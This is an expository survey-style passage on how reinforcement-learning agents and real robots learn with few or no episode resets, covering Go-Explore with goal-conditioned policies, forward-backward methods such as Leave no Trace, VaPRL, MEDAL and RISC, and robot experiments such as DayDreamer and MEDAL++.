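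## Can an agent travel back to a state instead of restoring it?

A robot cannot load a saved state, but it can sometimes return to an earlier one by itself. An agent has three ways to return to a state it wants to explore from. It can restore the state, which requires a simulator. It can replay the actions that first led there, which requires a world that always responds the same way. Or it can run a goal-conditioned policy, a learned behaviour that takes a target state as input and chooses actions to reach it. Only the policy can adjust when something goes differently on the way.

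Replay fails quickly once the world is random. Suppose a route requires the agent to switch actions at exactly the right time on 20 occasions. With sticky actions, each switch comes late 25% of the time, so a replay gets all 20 right in about 0.3% of attempts. *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019) used replay as one of its comparison methods. Replay had difficulty exploring a small maze in which the agent's starting position varied, and it could not avoid dangerous obstacles on Atari games with sticky actions.

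### Following a trail of cells

Ecoffet and colleagues built a version of Go-Explore that still keeps an archive of cells but returns to them with a goal-conditioned policy and never loads a saved game. The policy, π(a | s, g), gives the probability of each action a when the game is in state s and the goal is cell g.

Giving the policy a distant cell as its goal did not work well in early tests, so the program looks up the best known route to that cell and gives the policy one cell of the route at a time. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each cell it reaches and 3 for the last one. It may also skip ahead by up to nine cells, which lets it take shortcuts that the recorded route missed. For example, if its next goal is cell 12 and it arrives in cell 17, that counts as reaching the goal, and cell 18 becomes the new goal.

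At first, the agent crosses a difficult obstacle only by luck, so it has few successes to learn from. To learn more from them, 16 of the 256 parallel actors replay stored routes instead of playing. A technique called self-imitation learning then makes the recorded actions more likely wherever they led to more reward than the policy's estimate.

An agent can also get stuck because its policy has become too sure of a wrong action. If it takes longer to reach the next cell than the recorded route did, the program makes its choices more random. It divides the network's raw scores for the actions by

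e = 1 + (0.01 d)²

where d is the number of steps by which the agent is overdue. At 100 steps, e is 2, and odds of 100 to 1 in favour of an action fall to 10 to 1. At 200 steps, e is 5 and the odds are about 2.5 to 1. An agent that is making good progress gets no extra randomness, so the rule adds little risk of derailment.

After the agent arrives, it explores with either random actions or the policy that brought it there, chosen with equal probability. When it uses the policy, the program sets it a series of new goals, such as a neighbouring cell that it has never visited. On Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, the policy found over four times as many new cells as random actions did. The two were equally good at the start of training, but the policy improved as it learned general skills. Once the agent has learned to cross one kind of obstacle, it can use that skill elsewhere, whereas with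 random actions it has to find a way across by chance each time.

### Scores with and without restoring

The table compares the average scores of the two versions, both with cells based on knowledge of the game.

| Game | Returning by state restore | Returning with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,731,645 | 97,728 |
| Pitfall | 102,571 | 20,093 |

The version that restores states scored about 18 times as much as the policy-based version on Montezuma's Revenge and 5 times as much on Pitfall. Other differences account for some of this gap. The restoring version used about 20 billion frames on Montezuma's Revenge and 25 billion on Pitfall, counting its ten exploration runs and the second phase. The policy-based version used 12 and 10 billion, and its scores were still rising when training stopped. The two versions also divided the screen into cells of different sizes. Still,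 the policy-based agent scored far more than the average human player on both games, so Go-Explore's success does not depend entirely on restoring states.

Travelling back can even be an advantage in the busy-highway problem. A robot that has to start from the kerb each time cannot save its progress after each lane it crosses by luck, so it is much more likely to find the bridge first. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest recording how often the agent succeeds in reaching each cell, so that a short but unreliable route doesn't replace a longer, safer one, though they did not need this for the two games.

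### Each journey starts with a reset

Restoring the simulator's state is "not a requirement" for Go-Explore, as Ecoffet and colleagues write, but their agent still relies on episode resets. When a new episode begins, the agent chooses a cell to return to and sets out from the start of the game. If it goes too long without reaching its next goal or finding a new cell, the program ends the episode, because the agent may be stuck. An episode could last at most 400,000 frames, so 12 billion frames required at least 30,000 restarts.

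The agent also learned to use deaths as resets. Losing a life carried no penalty, so on Montezuma's Revenge it deliberately died to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance sooner. It often reached the treasure room at the end of the level with no lives left, and in that case a bug in the Atari software prevented it from going on to the next level. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore ended each episode at the first death.

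Guo and colleagues' method, developed independently, also runs in episodes. Their *trajectory-conditioned policy* receives a stretch of the recorded route as input, not just the next cell. It uses an attention mechanism to weigh parts of the route by their relevance and help choose the next action. The agent averaged 22,616 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 12,446 on Pitfall after 3.2 billion frames. Given the same information about the character's location, PPO with a novelty reward scored 12,338 on Montezuma's Revenge and 0 on Pitfall, which suggests that following old routes provides a benefit beyond that of a novelty reward alone.

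With the same number of frames, policy-based Go-Explore scored about 18,000 points more than Guo and colleagues' method on Montezuma's Revenge and about 6,000 more on Pitfall. Ecoffet and colleagues think this may be because their agent can use its policy to explore after it returns to a state, while Guo and colleagues' agent explored mainly through random actions.

Latent Go-Explore removes the need to design cells. Gallouédec and Dellandréa (2022), in *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, trained a network to turn each observation into a short list of numbers, so that the program can measure how crowded the region around each visited state is. It ranks the states from least to most crowded and chooses the one with rank R as its goal with probability

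p(1 − p)^(R − 1)

If p were 0.1, the state in the emptiest region would have a 10% chance of being chosen, and the next would have a 9% chance. The agent then follows the route that first led to the chosen state, skipping some of the points along it.

In a simulated maze, this agent covered almost all the space it could reach within 100,000 steps. With a simulated robot arm, it also explored more than policy-based Go-Explore with simple grid cells. On Montezuma's Revenge, it found slightly more cells than policy-based Go-Explore did without knowledge of the game, but far fewer than the roughly 5,000 that Go-Explore found with both that knowledge and state restore.

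Gallouédec and Dellandréa state that their method needs every episode to begin in the same state, because this guarantees that the agent can reach all the states it has reached before. If the starting state changes, the old route may not work, and the goal may be impossible to reach. In the robot task, the simulator put both the arm and the object back after every 50 actions.

More recent methods still train in episodes. In *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent travels to the edge of the region it knows and then tries to reach the main goal within the same episode. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) likewise divides each episode into travel and exploration. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a simulator that can start from any state.

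*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) directs Go-Explore towards regions that the agent has gone around but never entered. It restores saved states on Montezuma's Revenge, but in simulated homes the agent walks to every target it selects. Walking suits that task because an agent that only looks around can usually leave a room the way it came in.

### The cost of walking

Suppose an agent explores a corridor 1,000 steps long and discovers one new step per trip. If it starts each trip from the beginning, it takes

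1 + 2 + 3 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 steps

and only 1,000 of these are new. With state restore, it takes just the 1,000 new steps and does no travelling at all. At ten actions a second, that is the difference between about 14 hours and 100 seconds.

The total number of steps grows with the square of the distance, so a corridor twice as long takes about four times as many. Longer bursts of exploration reduce the total. If the agent could advance 100 steps per trip, it would need only 100 + 200 + … + 1,000 = 5,500 steps. But when progress is difficult, most bursts advance much less than that or fail, and every failure adds another trip.

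An agent in one unbroken run could avoid much of this by staying at the frontier and exploring from there. It still has to travel to explore somewhere else, or to return to the frontier after an attempt has taken it away.

These journeys have some benefits. In Ecoffet and colleagues' experiments, the agent found about twice as many new cells while returning as it did by acting randomly after it arrived. It also practised its route each time, whereas an agent that restores states has to practise later, in a separate training phase.

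### Exploring in one unbroken run

In *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2024) came close to running Go-Explore without resets. They adapted PEG, an exploration algorithm whose policies practise inside a learned world model. Their agent travels towards a goal for a fixed number of steps, explores for the same number and then chooses another goal from wherever it is. The simulator resets it at most a few times during training.

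Both versions tested did better than earlier reset-free methods on seven of the eight simulated tasks. The exception was closing a door, whose movement may have been hard for the world model to learn.

The simpler version, reset-free PEG, explored too widely. In one task, a four-legged robot had to walk from the centre of a square room to the top-right corner, but it spread its time over the whole room. The other version, MoReFree, therefore spends part of its time going back and forth between the task's starting state and its goal, exploring after each journey. On the three hardest tasks, it collected 1.3 to 5 times as much experience of the places relevant to the task and performed 13% to 45% better.

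Objects still tended to end up in corners and against walls, where they could stay for a long time. MoReFree learned to pick up or push a block out of these places, which shows that a policy can recover from a bad position if there is a way out, but the tasks were designed so that there always was one. In the easier block tasks, the simulator kept the block within fixed limits, and in the harder ones, walls around the table stopped it from falling off.

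Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *NeoRL*, took a different approach, in which the agent never chooses an old state to return to. Like UCRL2, NeoRL follows the best policy for the most favourable model that fits its data, but it also handles continuous quantities such as angles and speeds. After T steps in a single run, its regret is, with high probability, at most

C · Γ_T · √T

where C is a constant and Γ_T measures how hard the environment is to learn from T observations. For many smooth systems Γ_T grows slowly, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

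The guarantee depends on a *bounded energy* assumption. For every policy the agent may choose, there must be a measure of energy V such that

average of V(x′) ≤ γV(x) + K

where x is the current state, x′ is the next one, K is a constant and γ is a number below 1 (here it has nothing to do with discounting). If γ = 0.9 and K = 1, the average energy eventually settles at 10 or less, so the system cannot run out of control. Sukhija and colleagues also assume that random noise affects every part of the state. Under their assumptions, the long-run average cost is the same wherever the system starts. This rules out lasting damage, because an arm that has broken its only cup faces a different future from one that has not.

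In seven simulated environments, including a pendulum, a racing car and a soft robotic arm, NeoRL reached the best possible average cost in about 1,000 steps without a reset. Sukhija and colleagues also tested it on a pole-balancing task that reset whenever the pole fell, and it needed fewer resets than the three methods they compared it with.

### One-way transitions

If no sequence of actions leads from the agent's current state to its goal, no goal-conditioned policy can reach it, however much it is trained. For example, the archive may contain a state in which the arm holds the cup halfway to the shelf. If the cup then falls out of reach, the archive still lists that state and the route to it, but the arm can no longer carry out the first action.

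The agent may not be able to tell a goal it cannot reach from one it has not yet learned to reach. In both cases, policy-based Go-Explore gives up and starts a new episode. In one unbroken run, giving up on the goal leaves the agent where it is.

Even a small risk of an irreversible mistake matters when exploration takes many trips. Suppose each of the 1,000 trips along the corridor has a 1% chance of ending in a trap. With state restore or episode resets, the agent would fall into a trap about ten times and carry on each time. Without either, its chance of completing all 1,000 trips is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

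A better policy for travelling would make the known part of each trip safer, but it would not remove the danger at the frontier, where the agent has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. Guo and colleagues suggest limiting which states the agent may try to reach, but this requires somebody to know in advance which states are dangerous.

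## Can an agent learn to undo its own actions?

An agent can provide its own episode resets if it learns two behaviours, one that does the task and one that puts everything back. Weiqiao Han, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel trained policies for both on a complicated manipulation task in *Learning Compound Multi-Step Controllers under Unknown Dynamics* (2015). When the forward policy failed, the reset policy took over. Researchers now call the general scheme *forward-backward reinforcement learning*.

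### Taking turns

In the usual version, the two policies alternate, and each continues from wherever the other one stopped. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, write this as a reward that changes with the time. If one turn lasts H steps, the agent earns

r(s, a) in steps 1 to H, 2H + 1 to 3H, …

r_ρ(s, a) in steps H + 1 to 2H, 3H + 1 to 4H, …

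where r is the reward for the task and r_ρ is a reward for getting back to the starting distribution ρ.

For the arm that has to put a cup on a shelf, a turn of 300 steps lasts 30 seconds. The arm earns a reward of 1 in its forward turn when the cup stands on the shelf, and in its backward turn when the cup is back at its place on the table. At first, the forward policy will probably only nudge the cup a few centimetres, so the backward policy only has to learn to nudge it back. As the forward policy improves, it leaves the cup further away, and the backward policy practises on harder problems. Eventually the forward policy lifts the cup onto the shelf and the backward policy returns it to the table.

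The alternation stops the agent from staying at the goal, as the ordinary learner did in EARL's door task. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this on a simulated toy in which a cup has to catch a ball hanging below it. After catching the ball, an agent with only a forward policy kept it in the cup because that earned the maximum reward, and it never learned to catch the ball from below. An agent with a reset policy kept tipping the ball out and learned to catch it without outside resets.

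The drawback is that the agent spends about half of its practice undoing the task. Eysenbach and colleagues also assume that the agent can return to the start from at least one of the states with the highest reward. If the arm could push the cup onto the shelf but not grip it there, every success would stop training until someone took the cup down.

### Stopping before it is too late

*Leave no Trace* also uses the reset policy as a safety check. Han's reset policy took over after a failure, but this one takes over before an action that it probably could not undo. The program estimates Q_reset(s, a), the total reward that the reset policy can expect to collect after action a in state s. It carries out the forward policy's action only if

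Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

where Q_min is a threshold that the researcher chooses. If the estimate is too low, the program cancels the action and the reset policy starts at once. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an *early abort*.

If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the estimated probability that a reset will succeed. Suppose the threshold is 0.4. The arm may slide the cup across the middle of the table, where the estimate is 0.9, but not towards the edge, where it is 0.2. As the reset policy gets better at retrieving the cup from near the edge, the estimate there rises. Once it passes 0.4, the forward policy can practise there too.

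A neural network's estimates are least reliable in new situations, so the program trains a group of value functions, usually 20, each with different random starting weights. In most of the experiments, a low estimate from any one of them triggered an abort.

If the agent gets stuck anyway, the reset policy makes up to N attempts to return. If all N fail, the agent receives a *hard reset*, which a person would perform on a real robot. N failures show only that the current reset policy could not get out of the state, which may still be reversible.

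The table gives the main results. The pusher is an arm that moves a puck to a target and can knock the puck out of reach. The cheetah runs along a 14-metre clifftop that it can fall off.

| Task | What changed | Hard resets | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | Threshold raised from 0 to 0.4 | 78% fewer | No more steps to solve the task |
| Pusher | Leave no Trace instead of a reset after every attempt | Half as many | Same final reward, reached somewhat more slowly |
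| Pusher | Threshold raised to 80, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 33% fewer | Nearly the same reward |
| Cheetah | Leave no Trace instead of a reset after every attempt | About a tenth as many | Substantially higher final reward |

Early aborts probably helped the cheetah because a fall did not end its attempt. Without them, a cheetah that fell spent the rest of the attempt at the bottom of the cliff, where it could learn nothing about running along the top.

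Letting the agent try more times to reset itself also reduced hard resets. In a separate test with the pusher, one attempt before each call for help reduced them by 64%. Four attempts reduced them to about 14% of the original number, but the reward fell by up to a quarter because the agent spent longer in states it could not leave. With the cheetah, more attempts brought hard resets close to zero without lowering the reward. These figures are medians over at most five simulated runs and exclude runs that failed to solve the task.

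In another experiment, the reset policy had the useful task of putting a peg into a hole, and the forward policy had to pull it out. Early aborts stopped the forward policy as soon as the reset policy was unlikely to get the peg back in, so at first the peg moved only slightly. As the reset policy improved, its attempts began further and further from the hole. An agent that always started with the peg outside the hole never learned to insert it. Go-Explore's backward algorithm also starts near the goal and works outwards, but it has to load saved states.

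### Learning about danger by getting stuck

The estimates behind early aborts come from experience that has to include failures. A new agent has never seen a cup go over the edge of the table, so its first estimate for a push towards the edge is whatever its untrained network produces. Suppose that estimate is 0.7, the program blocks actions with estimates below 0.4, and each failed reset lowers the estimate by a quarter. The first lost cup lowers it to about 0.53 and the second to about 0.39, so the program blocks the push only after two cups are lost.

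Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. Similarity helps because a network that has learned about the left edge of the table may also give a low estimate at the right edge. Losing two cups to learn this might be acceptable, but if the first fall also wrecks the gripper, the arm cannot use what it has learned.

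More caution can also keep the agent from learning which actions are safe. If the first estimate is 0.3, the program blocks the push from the beginning, and the agent may never discover that it was safe. This happened in the small grid when the threshold was high. Agents that aborted based on the lowest or average estimate explored too little to solve the task, while those that aborted only when every estimate was low still explored efficiently. In the tasks with continuous movement, the choice between these rules made little difference.

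The method also counts every hard reset as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty, but did not test this.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of reversibility with a rollback to an earlier state. On CliffWalking, a standard grid task beside a cliff, this method reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average reward by 55%. The rollback was critical to these gains, but it is a form of state restore, so a robot could not use it unless it had learned to physically return to the earlier state.

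### Where should the backward policy go?

Simulator resets usually return the agent to the start because the final test begins there. A backward policy can aim for any state the agent can reach, and several methods aim for states that are better for practice.

Zhu and colleagues built R3L, a system for a robotic hand that replaces resets with RND's novelty reward. They argue that returning to one starting position makes practice too narrow. When they trained a simulated hand without resets to move an object to a target, the object stayed close to the target during training, but the policy did badly when tests began elsewhere. They also tried a conventional reset policy, which solved the easier tasks, but when the hand had to move a loose object, the results varied widely with the reset positions they picked.

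Learning without resets was especially hard from camera images. With exact object positions and a hand-written reward, standard learning took about 200,000 steps with resets and 500,000 without. With images, it took 800,000 steps with resets and failed without them. In simulation, R3L therefore used an extra network that compresses each image into a short description. The real hand learned without this network. From nearly all starting positions, it turned a valve to within 15 degrees of the target after 17 hours of training and moved beads to within 2 centimetres of their targets after 5 hours. But novelty is not always the best aim. On EARL's door task, R3L did worse than a policy that returned to the start.

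*VaPRL: as far back as the agent can manage.* Sharma, Gupta and colleagues' method, Value-accelerated Persistent Reinforcement Learning, chooses a starting state that suits the agent's current skill. For a goal g, it picks

C(g) = the state s closest to the original start, such that V(s, g) ≥ ε

where V(s, g) is the estimated value of trying to reach g from s, and ε is a fixed threshold. Suppose the arm's estimates for putting the cup on the shelf are 0.8 from just above the shelf, 0.3 from halfway up and 0.02 from the table. With ε = 0.5, the arm practises from just above the shelf. When the halfway estimate has risen to 0.6, it moves the practice there, and in the end it starts from the table.

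A single goal-conditioned policy carries the cup both to C(g) and to the shelf. The program reuses each step of experience by calculating the reward that step would have earned under other goals, so it must be able to compute the reward for any state and goal.

Sharma and colleagues tested VaPRL in simulation on moving a mug, closing a door and picking up a three-pronged object with a robotic hand. It learned the first two tasks at least as well as an agent with frequent resets. On the hand task, it performed 2.5 times as well as the next best method with few resets. It used 500 to 1,000 times fewer resets than ordinary training, and fewer than 20 in total. The researchers set the reset schedule, for example every 200,000 steps instead of every 200, so the finding is that the agent could still learn with so few resets.

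To check that the choice of starting states was responsible, they used the simulator to place the agent directly at C(g) in the mug task. That agent still learned better than agents that began at the original start or at random states.

*MEDAL: where an expert would be.* Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, send the agent back to states that appear in demonstrations. These include both easy states near the goal and hard ones near the start. The idea draws on a 2002 result by Sham Kakade and John Langford, in which the possible gap between a learned policy and the best one grows with

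max over s of ρ*(s) / μ(s)

where ρ*(s) is how often the best policy visits state s and μ(s) is how often practice starts there. If a good arm spends 5% of its time with the cup just above the shelf, but only 0.1% of practice starts there, the ratio for that state is 50. Starting there 5% of the time lowers it to 1.

The program cannot calculate these frequencies, so MEDAL trains a classifier C(s) to tell the two sources of states apart. The classifier should output 1 for a state from the demonstrations and 0 for a state that the backward policy has visited. The backward policy tries to make this difficult:

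min over π_b, max over C, of E_demo[log C(s)] + E_back[log(1 − C(s))]

Here π_b is the backward policy, and the two averages are over demonstration states and states that the policy has visited. In practice, the backward policy receives a reward of −log(1 − C(s)) at each step. A state that the classifier rates at 0.9 gives a reward of about 2.3, and one rated at 0.1 gives about 0.1. When the two sets of states match, the classifier can do no better than output 0.5 everywhere.

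On EARL's tasks, where a perfect score is 1.00, MEDAL scored 0.98 on the mug, 1.00 on the door and 0.40 on the peg. VaPRL scored 0.98, 0.94 and 0.00 on the same tasks. The peg result is the most notable because the other methods with rare resets all failed completely, but it is an average of only five runs, with a standard error of 0.16. When the researchers trained MEDAL's classifier on starting states instead of demonstrations, the agent learned more slowly.

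Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, removed the separate reset policy by training a robot on several tasks chosen so that the end of one could be the start of another. For example, a robot arm might learn to set a fallen cup upright, slide it to the middle of the table, put it on the shelf and take it down. If it drops the cup while reaching for the shelf, it practises setting the cup upright next. Every skill it practises, including recovering from a failure, is useful in itself.

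However, a person has to find tasks that fit together and write the rules for choosing the next one. Sharma and colleagues object that these rules are specific to each problem and take extra engineering. *Find Something You Can't Do* instead uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text, to help run the robot's practice.

### When should the policies switch?

Most of these methods give each policy a fixed amount of time. *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) introduces RISC, an algorithm that learns when to switch. RISC switches policies once the agent is likely to reach its current goal, because the agent would learn little from finishing a journey it has mastered. An early abort also cuts a policy's turn short, but because the agent may be unable to return.

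RISC measures the agent's competence as F = γᵏ, where k is the number of steps it needs to reach the goal. With γ = 0.99, F is 0.90 when the goal is 10 steps away and 0.37 when it is 100 steps away. The chance of switching at each step is

P(switch) = F × (1 − βᵗ)

where t is the length of the current turn so far and β is a number below 1. Even a competence of 0.1 would otherwise make the agent turn around after about ten steps on average, so it might go back and forth in a small area. To prevent this, RISC also sets a minimum length for each turn and, in some tasks, applies the rule to only a proportion of turns.

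Switching policies can make the learned values wrong. Suppose the arm is holding the cup ten steps from the shelf when the program switches to the backward policy. The correct value of that state for the forward policy is about 0.9. If the learning algorithm treats the switch as the end of an episode, it records a value of 0, although the arm was about to succeed. RISC switches most often in promising states like this one, so it still counts the reward that the forward policy could have earned.

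This correction mattered more than the switching rule. When Patil and colleagues removed the correction, performance on EARL dropped significantly, while removing the early switches caused only a modest drop. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) describes a related error in driving, where counting each collision as an ending adds a hidden penalty for collisions.

With both parts, RISC matched or beat the best earlier reset-free results on three of the four EARL tasks tested. On the door and peg tasks, it did at least as well as an agent with frequent resets. Patil and colleagues warn that RISC may not suit environments with irreversible states, because it seeks out unfamiliar areas more aggressively than other methods.

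### Practising the way back in a world model

A backward policy normally needs real steps to learn. Yang and colleagues adapted Go-Explore to long runs without resets, and their method, MoReFree, avoids many of these steps by training its policies on imagined attempts inside a world model. One goal-conditioned policy learns both to do the task and to return to a starting state. In the imagined attempts, its goal is a state from the final test 10% of the time, a starting state 10% of the time and a random state from past experience the other 80%.

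On its real journeys, the agent follows a similar mixture of goals. A fifth of the time, it goes back and forth between the start and the task's goal. Otherwise, it travels to places that are likely to improve the world model. The agent did worse when it pursued only starting states and task goals, and also when those goals were removed from either its real or its imagined journeys.

MoReFree needs no demonstrations or reward from the environment. It learns to estimate how many actions separate two states and uses that distance as its reward. Even so, it outperformed earlier reset-free methods on every task except closing a door. One of those methods, IBC, still failed when Yang and colleagues gave it three times as much practice. These experiments used exact positions and speeds, and the world model would probably be harder to learn from camera images.

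The methods differ in how much help they replace. The table describes the versions that the researchers tested.

| Method | Demonstrations | Other information supplied | Outside resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave no Trace | No | Rewards for both policies and a test of whether a reset worked | When the reset policy repeatedly fails |
| R3L | No | Pictures of the finished task | None |
| VaPRL | Yes | A reward for any state and goal | Every 200,000 to 400,000 steps |
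| MEDAL | Yes | The task reward | Every 100,000 to 200,000 steps in EARL |
| RISC | Yes, for three of four EARL tasks | The task reward and a test for reaching the start or goal | At EARL's rare intervals |
| MoReFree | No | Examples of starting and goal states | At most a few |

The need to check whether a reset worked is easy to overlook. A simulator can compare the current state exactly with the starting state, but a robot has to judge from its cameras whether the cup is back in place. If it wrongly accepts a cup lying on its side, the forward policy will start from there, and training will count the failed reset as a success for the backward policy.

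### When there is no way back

Apart from Leave no Trace, these methods depend on tasks where the agent can return to an earlier state. Sharma and colleagues suggest making a task reversible by building walls so that objects stay within reach. Walls would keep a cup on the table, but the arm could still break the cup.

Zhang and Weihs (2023), in *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset*, aim for as few resets as possible, not zero. They observe that learning without resets works only if researchers take care to avoid irreversible changes. An agent that can request a reset doesn't need such a carefully arranged environment, but it has to recognise when a reset is worth requesting.

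*Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments* (Lee, 2025) presents RSA, an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid irreversible states without being told what they look like in a particular task. Earlier methods often relied on such knowledge, for example a rule that the cup is lost if it is below table height. RSA represents a state by how the agent behaves in it. Whether the cup is behind the table or under a chair, the robot arm may reach about without moving it. A detector based on behaviour could recognise this similarity between the two situations.

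RSA also chooses practice states by how much the agent is learning from them, favouring those that are neither too easy nor too hard. VaPRL has a similar aim, but RSA is designed for a wider variety of starting states and goals. In Lee's experiments, RSA outperformed existing methods with fewer manual resets, in both reversible and irreversible environments. It still needed some manual resets, and a detector that relies on the agent's behaviour in a trap only works if the agent has some experience of being in one.

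## How well does learning without resets work on real robots?

Real robots have learned to walk, hang up a cloth and drive round a track with few or no manual resets. Some started with no skills and others with hundreds of demonstrations. Nearly all relied on a fence, a script or a second machine to keep from getting stuck.

### A four-legged robot learns to walk

Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, laid a four-legged Unitree A1 robot on its back and let it learn without a simulator, demonstrations or a reset policy. Within five minutes it could roll over onto its feet. Twenty minutes later it could stand, and after about an hour it walked at the intended speed. When the researchers then started pushing it over with a pole, it learned in another ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up quickly. SAC, which did badly on the cheetah when resets were rare, learned only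 to roll over.

The robot learned so much in an hour partly because its policy also trained in a world model, on large batches of imagined attempts, each 16 steps long. The reward also helped. It had five parts, for an upright body, for the positions of the hips, shoulders and knees, and for speed. Each part counted only while the robot scored at least 0.7 on all the earlier ones, so there was usually a small improvement within reach.

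Falling over did not leave this robot stuck, because getting up was part of the task. People still had to move it whenever it reached the edge of the training area, but they did not change its posture. A filter removed rapid commands that might have damaged the motors, and a printed shell protected the robot. The learning curve comes from a single training run.

Wu and colleagues also trained two arms to move objects back and forth between two bins, rewarding them only for picking an object up and for where they dropped it. One arm moved 2.5 balls a minute after 8 hours, close to the speed of a person using a joystick. The other moved a soft object 3.1 times a minute after 10 hours. This task resets itself, since an object in the second bin can go back to the first unless it gets stuck in a corner. The second arm's bins had flat floors, so the researchers tied the object to the gripper with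 string, which the arm sometimes used to pull the object out of a corner.

### Thirty hours of doing and undoing

MEDAL, which sends an agent back to states from demonstrations, had worked only in simulation. Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues adapted it for a Franka robot arm in *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) and called the result MEDAL++. For each of four tasks, a person gave 50 demonstrations of doing the task and 50 of undoing it, and the arm then trained for 30 hours from camera images. Its reward came from a classifier trained to recognize success from the final images of the demonstrations, rather than from a hand-written function. The arm earned more reward the more its own images resembled those final images.

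People reset the scene during the first half hour to give the arm varied situations to learn from, and about once an hour afterwards. The table compares the final policies with policies that only imitated the demonstrations, each tested 50 times.

| Task | Imitation only | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube from familiar positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube from unfamiliar positions | 8% | 82% |
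| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

The two cube results suggest that much of the improvement came from practising in positions that the demonstrations never covered. The arm also learned to try again after missing the cloth, whereas the imitating policy tended to repeat a memorised movement. The policy that had practised still failed between 38% and 54% of the time on the three harder tasks.

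The Stanford AI Lab account of the same work reports about 20 hours of practice and fewer than 50 interventions. At the reported rate of about 3.5 steps a second, the paper's 300,000 steps would take about 24 hours, so the difference may come from how each source counted pauses. Either way, a person had to help the arm between once every 24 minutes and once an hour.

The experiment did not test whether people could have used their time better by giving more demonstrations. In a study cited in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), Mirchandani and colleagues found that for some tasks a few extra demonstrations helped more than many autonomous attempts.

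### A car that drives on after a crash

Honda and colleagues trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast round a slippery indoor track without a map or demonstrations. The driving policy learned from scratch, but the reset policy was a fixed controller that took over after a crash. It used a simple model of the car to compare thousands of possible movements, and backed the car away from the wall at no more than 1 metre per second. Once the car had gone 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds, without touching anything, the driving policy resumed.

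Their method, ReBound, values a crash by how long the recovery takes. The learning target for the action that caused it is

r + γᴸ V(s′)

where r includes a penalty for hitting the wall, s′ is the state after recovery and L is the number of steps until the driving policy takes over again. With γ = 0.99 and a recovery of 40 steps, or two seconds, the car keeps about 67% of the value of driving on. If the crash counted as the end of an episode, it would keep none. If the car never recovered, L would be infinite and the formula would also give zero, but Honda and colleagues assume that this never happens and that neither the car nor the track gets damaged.

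Training on the first track took 900 episodes of at most 25 seconds, or about six hours of driving, plus pauses for computation. The only human help was placing the car on the track and changing its batteries. The trained car averaged 2.0 metres per second, compared with 1.4 for a version that treated each crash as an ending and 0.4 for a model-based controller that did not learn. The car then continued learning on a second, longer track, where it averaged 20.5 metres per test, about half a lap. These figures come from one training run per track, and the results varied widely with the starting position.

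Flexible hoses enclosed both tracks, so the car could not leave them. The speed limit was 3 metres per second.

### Choosing tasks to suit the scene

*Find Something You Can't Do* questions whether a robot should learn to reset at all, because a robot that could restore any disturbed scene would already have much of the skill it is supposed to be learning. The paper's system, FIND, therefore leaves the scene as it is and looks for something useful to practise there.

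A vision-language model identifies which of eight tasks are possible at the table, such as opening a drawer or hanging a mug on a stand. It chooses among them with probability proportional to 1 − p, where p is the task's recent success rate, so a task that succeeds 40% of the time is six times as likely to be chosen as one that succeeds 90% of the time. The model then compares pictures from before and after the attempt to decide whether it succeeded. In a separate test, it judged all 100 pairs of pictures correctly and chose a feasible task in 96 of 100 scenes.

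The Franka arm in this experiment started with π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, and 50 demonstrations of each task. Reinforcement learning added small corrections to the model's movements. Average success, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9% over five training runs.

In one six-hour run, the arm made 456 attempts and needed help 30 times, an average of once every 12 minutes. It needed help 21 times after dropping an object in an awkward position, 7 times after getting objects stuck together and twice after pushing something out of reach. The arm was physically capable of fixing all but the last kind of problem. Most of the others occurred in positions that its training data barely covered, so the arm was least able to recover in the situations its own mistakes created.

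*Tether* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needed far less help. Its Franka arm practised for 26 hours in a household-like setting, and people stepped in five times, for about a minute in total. They intervened in 0.26% of attempts, which implies about 1,900 attempts, and more than 1,000 succeeded. A vision-language model again chose the tasks and judged the results. As in Gupta and colleagues' multi-task method, even a failed attempt normally left the scene ready for another task.

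Tether adapts demonstrations rather than discovering new behaviour by reinforcement learning. It takes one of at most ten demonstrations, finds the same points on the objects now in front of the robot, and bends the demonstrated path to pass through them. Other policies trained on its successful attempts became competitive with policies trained on human demonstrations. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a pretrained model controlled a robot that played with objects for up to eight hours at a time to collect data for a world model.

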